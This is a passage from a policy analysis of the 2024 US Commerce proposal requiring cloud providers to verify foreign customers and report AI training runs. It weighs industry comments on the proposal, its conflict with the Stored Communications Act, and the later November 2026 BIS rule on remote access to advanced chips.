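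The proposed text mostly supports this. Section 7.306 describes in some detail what an ADP should contain, including which risks to consider and where to look for warning signs. But the program only has to be "appropriate" to the provider's size and products, so an applicant cannot tell how much is enough. Commerce also said little about how to apply, beyond telling providers to send a written request electronically.

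A decision could also take a long time, because the Secretary would first have to consult the heads of Defense, Justice and Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence. With only a year to comply, a cautious company would have to build a CIP while it waited, and would then have less reason to want the exemption. Commerce described the exemption as a way to reduce costs, but assumed in its own estimate that every company would build a CIP.

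The Institute for Security and Technology, which was studying how ADPs might work, reached much the same conclusions as CCIA. Its support carries some weight because it is not a trade association, although its study drew on industry input. It pointed out that a provider that lost its exemption would immediately violate the rule because it had no CIP.

Unlike CCIA, the Institute for Security and Technology proposed specific changes. It suggested that Commerce pause the one-year deadline for a CIP while a provider made a good-faith effort to set up an ADP. If the effort failed, the year would start then. Commerce would also publish the minimum elements of an acceptable ADP and give providers a reasonable chance to fix problems before losing an exemption.

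The US Chamber went further, asking the government to revise or rescind Executive Order 13984 and Commerce to drop the CIP. Failing that, Voci asked Commerce to limit the CIP to customers from countries of concern, or at least to exempt customers from allied countries and close trading partners. Either change would reduce the number of checks but also give attackers a reason to pose as Canadians or Germans as well as Americans.

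The Chamber also wanted a clear timeline for decisions, written reasons for any denial, and a right to appeal. A provider would not have to build a CIP while its application or appeal was pending, and would then have at least two years to build one. Before losing an exemption, a provider would receive a written explanation and a chance to correct the problem.

Giving providers written reasons and a chance to fix problems would be a small burden for Commerce and would address most of CCIA's complaints. The Chamber's timing is harder to defend. If an application took a year and an appeal six months, a provider with an inadequate ADP could go three and a half years without a CIP. The think tank's plan would leave a shorter gap, and only for providers making a real effort, but it would still need a deadline for Commerce's decision.

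## AI-training reports, the fear of losing customers abroad, and what became of the rule

Even with an exemption from the CIP on the US Chamber's generous terms, providers would still have had to file the AI-training reports. CCIA pointed this out in half a sentence of its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*. Its only other comment on the reports was that they "will compromise the public's trust in U.S. IaaS providers". It did not explain why or ask Commerce to change or drop them.

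The joint letter that CCIA (2024) signed makes a fuller case. The signers asked Commerce to split the rule in two and take more time over the AI provisions. They also asked it to clarify whether and how the reports fit with the Stored Communications Act, objected that cloud providers do not readily know how their customers train models, and suggested limiting the reports to countries of concern. CCIA endorsed these positions by signing, but its own filing includes none of them.

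BSA, which filed separately, gave the best reason for a split. Executive Order 13984 is about people who misuse rented servers, while the AI provisions would mostly have covered customers doing something legal. BSA thought identity checks for AI training could play an important role if Commerce aimed them at the most capable models.

### The Stored Communications Act

The joint letter only asked Commerce to clarify how the rule and the Act interact, but BSA, like SIIA, argued that they conflict. Under the Act, the government can get basic details about a customer with a subpoena, other records with a court order, and the content of communications with a warrant. BSA found that the first half of the AI-training report closely matches the Act's list of basic details. The government would need a court order or a warrant to get the second half, which covers the training run. Section 7.308 would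 have required providers to send Commerce the whole report without a subpoena, court order, or warrant.

Commerce could have answered that IEEPA lets the president require reports on the transactions it covers. A court would then have had to decide whether that general power overrides a specific ban on disclosure. The proposal's preamble does not address the question.

Customer consent offered a more practical solution. BSA listed consent among the Act's exceptions but thought none of the exceptions fitted the proposed reports. It did not say why a provider could not write permission to report into its contract with anyone renting a large number of chips. Doing so would have eased the legal problem, but providers would have lost customers who refused.

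### What providers can see

The US-China Business Council (USCBC), which represents more than 270 American companies that do business in China, explained the visibility problem in more detail than the joint letter. Cloud providers generally do not look at what their customers run, because customers would not store sensitive data on machines the provider could inspect. Providers therefore cannot evaluate a customer's model or training practices. USCBC also thought it extremely unlikely that customers would hand over such information for a report to the US government.

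USCBC overstated one part of this when it wrote that providers must know whether a transaction could result in the training of a covered model. The proposal required a report only from a provider that had "knowledge" of such a transaction, and it did not tell providers to inspect their customers' work.

As the proposal defined it, however, knowledge did not require certainty, so a cautious provider might have reported every large order from abroad.

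BSA suggested that Commerce use the threshold of 10^26 computing operations from Executive Order 14110. At a reasonable estimate of 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, one Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip in 2024, would perform about 3 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. A training run at the threshold would therefore need roughly 32,000 of these chips for three months, an order so large that any provider would notice it and know who the customer was.

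A provider cannot tell from the size of an order what the chips are for. BSA conceded that providers cannot distinguish training from other heavy uses, and that a computing threshold would miss powerful smaller models. Providers also could not normally see whether a model had tens of billions of parameters or could help with hacking, and the proposed definition depended on both.

The contents of the report were a bigger problem than the trigger. A provider would have known the customer's name and payment details, and it could have estimated the maximum number of operations from the number of chips and the length of the rental. It would not have known most of the details about the customer's training and security that the second half of the report required. BSA added that contracts and some local laws limit what providers may look at. The argument that providers can't see what their customers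 are doing is therefore strong against most of the second half, but weak against a duty to report that a large training run seems to be under way.

BSA proposed that foreign customers report to the US government themselves once they used a set amount of computing power. The provider would only check that the customer had filed. This would avoid most of the conflict with the Stored Communications Act and put the questions to the company that knows the answers. Commerce would have had to trust the customer's answers whether the customer or the provider submitted them. A more serious weakness is that a customer could split its order among several providers and stay below the threshold at each. BSA also wanted an international system in which developers report to their home governments, which then share the information.

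The joint letter suggested limiting reports to countries of concern, which would have spared AI companies in places like France and Canada. This limit would have worked only if Commerce also covered companies from countries of concern when they rented cloud services through subsidiaries elsewhere, which the letter did not mention.

### Who said customers would leave

CCIA uses the phrase "global competitiveness" once in its own filing, in a list of things the CIP might harm. It does not say that customers would move to foreign providers.

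The joint letter goes further, warning that foreign customers might avoid US services if they thought American providers were collecting personal information to share with the police. Its signers were especially worried that the CIP could increase tensions over the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework, which lets companies send Europeans' personal data to participating American firms and depends on a European Commission finding that the United States protects the data adequately. That was a reasonable worry, since the EU's highest court had struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of US government access to data. But the argument fits the AI-training reports better, because they would have gone straight to Commerce, while the CIP records would have stayed with the provider until investigators asked for them.

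Other groups were more specific. BSA predicted that customers might shift to foreign providers if they had to wait for an identity check before using an account. The proposal partly met this concern, because it let providers decide what limited use to allow in the meantime. BSA also argued that criminal penalties would make foreign providers more attractive. Before imposing a special measure, it wanted the Secretary to consider whether customers would switch to foreign services, where abuse would be harder to stop.

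USCBC expected the rule to benefit Huawei and Alibaba, which it called the largest cloud infrastructure providers after the American ones. It expected them to gain most in emerging markets, where it thought people worry less about foreign data collection. If so, higher costs and more paperwork would drive customers away there, rather than the privacy fears in the joint letter. USCBC also warned that the rule could encourage other governments to restrict foreign cloud services. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, made a related point in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), which warned of the appearance of improper US interference with foreign users.

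In the preamble to its 2024 proposal, the Department of Commerce noted that some commenters had already predicted in 2021 that the threat of special measures would cost American companies business, as foreigners moved to providers based abroad. It did not name them. ITIF's *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats* (2021) and a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) were among the 21 comments, but there is no sign that CCIA filed one. CCIA had used similar reasoning about a different policy in October 2020, when it told Commerce that proposed export controls on "foundational technologies" would limit sales to global customers and deter other countries from adopting American technology (CCIA, 2020).

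The evidence for all these predictions is thin. The joint letter, BSA and USCBC gave no sales figures, customer surveys or examples of lost contracts. ITIF criticized the government for publishing little evidence about the threat the rule addressed, and the same criticism applies to the industry's claims about customers.

The risk of losing customers probably varied with the type of customer. Someone renting one small server can switch providers in an afternoon, so even a short identity check might drive them away. A company that needs thousands of advanced chips has far fewer alternatives. Some departing customers might have moved to foreign subsidiaries of US companies, which the rule did not treat as US providers, although a subsidiary that resold its parent's capacity might still have counted as a foreign reseller.

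### What happened to the proposal

Commerce received nearly 500 comments on the proposal. It had not issued a final rule by January 20, 2025, when President Trump returned to office and revoked Executive Order 14110.

That removed the presidential instruction behind the AI-training reports and the explicit instruction to make foreign resellers verify their customers. Commerce could have tried to base the reseller duty on Executive Order 13984, which mentions people who sublease cloud services. That order appears to still be in force, and the national emergency it depends on certainly is. The president extended the emergency in March 2026 through April 1, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), a summary of the official notice.

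Commerce could therefore still finish the identity-check half of the rule. It does not seem to have done so, or to have formally withdrawn the proposal. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. It is unclear whether the rulemaking (RIN 0694-AJ35) is on the government's latest regulatory agenda, the list of rules that agencies plan to issue.

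Attention in Washington had meanwhile shifted from anonymous hackers to Chinese AI companies. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in another country. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that rule.

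Congress addressed the rental problem directly with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*, 2026). The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology as it regulates exports. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief on the Senate version from the think tank IAPS, supports giving BIS this power but argues that the bill defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

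The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which signed the 2024 joint letter, objected to the bill in a letter to congressional leaders (ITI, 2025). It argued that the bill could make American companies less competitive and asked for a narrower version. It cited China's growing chip production and Chinese AI companies' efforts to win over governments in developing countries. These facts show that American companies face competition, but not that they have lost customers because of cloud rules.

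### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips on November 19, 2026, effective the same day. The rule has its own number, RIN 0694-AK50, so it is not the final version of the 2024 proposal. According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

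The rule requires anyone exporting advanced AI chips, or transferring them abroad, to get a license if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data center anywhere outside the United States that serves certain companies. These companies have a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea.

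Only a significant volume of computing power triggers the requirement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. About 760 H100 chips would reach it. At the rate assumed earlier, those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule reaches much smaller users than BSA's threshold would have. The rule also adds up the computing power of linked data centers that work as one, so it is harder to stay under the limit by spreading the work.

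The license requirement also applies if a data center starts serving such customers after it has received the chips. Data centers that were already serving them have 90 days to get a license if they want to continue. BIS will decide applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

A separate part of the rule requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

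| | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| What it regulates | Renting out computing capacity | Exporting advanced chips or transferring them abroad |
| Who must comply | US cloud providers and, through them, foreign resellers | Chip exporters and overseas data centers |
| Which customers matter | All foreign customers | Companies based in, or with an ultimate parent in, Macau or an arms-embargoed country |
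| Minimum size | None for identity checks; undecided for AI-training reports | 12 million units of total processing performance |
| Customer checks | A written program covering listed details, verification and two years of records | "Robust due diligence", including on ownership |
| Main consequence | Identify the customer and report certain AI training | Get a license |
| Main legal basis | IEEPA | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
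| Public comments | Before any final rule | After the rule took effect |

Under the new rule, data centers and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). But this duty serves the license requirement, and it does not appear to require anything like the CIP's standard list of details for every foreign customer.

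Data centers should also need to know less about customers' work than the AI-training reports would have required. A data center has to know who is renting its chips and how many, but it does not have to describe how a customer trains a model. Indirect access will be harder to police. BSA complained in 2024 that providers cannot see what happens inside a reseller's business, and a data center that sells through resellers will have the same difficulty.

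The two measures would cover different customers. A hacker who rents one server under a false name would have faced identity checks under the 2024 proposal, but the 2026 rule would not affect him. The new rule's main target is a customer like a Chinese AI company that rents 10,000 advanced chips from a Malaysian data center. The 2024 proposal would have covered that company only if an American provider supplied the capacity. The new rule also does not seem to cover chips that stay in the United States, because nobody exports them, while the 2024 proposal would have covered foreign customers who rented those chips.

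The legal method is different too. The law firm Wiley Rein explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud is not an export. The new rule largely works around that position by controlling the shipment of the chip according to who will use it. Wiley Rein thinks the rule narrows the old position considerably without abandoning it. Johnson reported that BIS relied on the 2018 export control law to act without first asking for comments.

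The rule focuses on particular countries, as the joint letter had requested for AI-training reports, but this is not evidence that CCIA or the other signers influenced it. BIS describes the control as an extension of its existing chip restrictions, which already applied to companies based in those countries. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, likewise welcomed the rule as a way to close gaps in export controls. The rule is also much tougher than the letter's proposal, which would have required only a report, and it burdens trade with friendly countries such as Singapore.

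CCIA does not appear to have taken a public position on the Remote Access Security Act or the November rule. It did not sign ITI's 2025 letter. BIS is accepting comments on the new rule until January 19, 2027.
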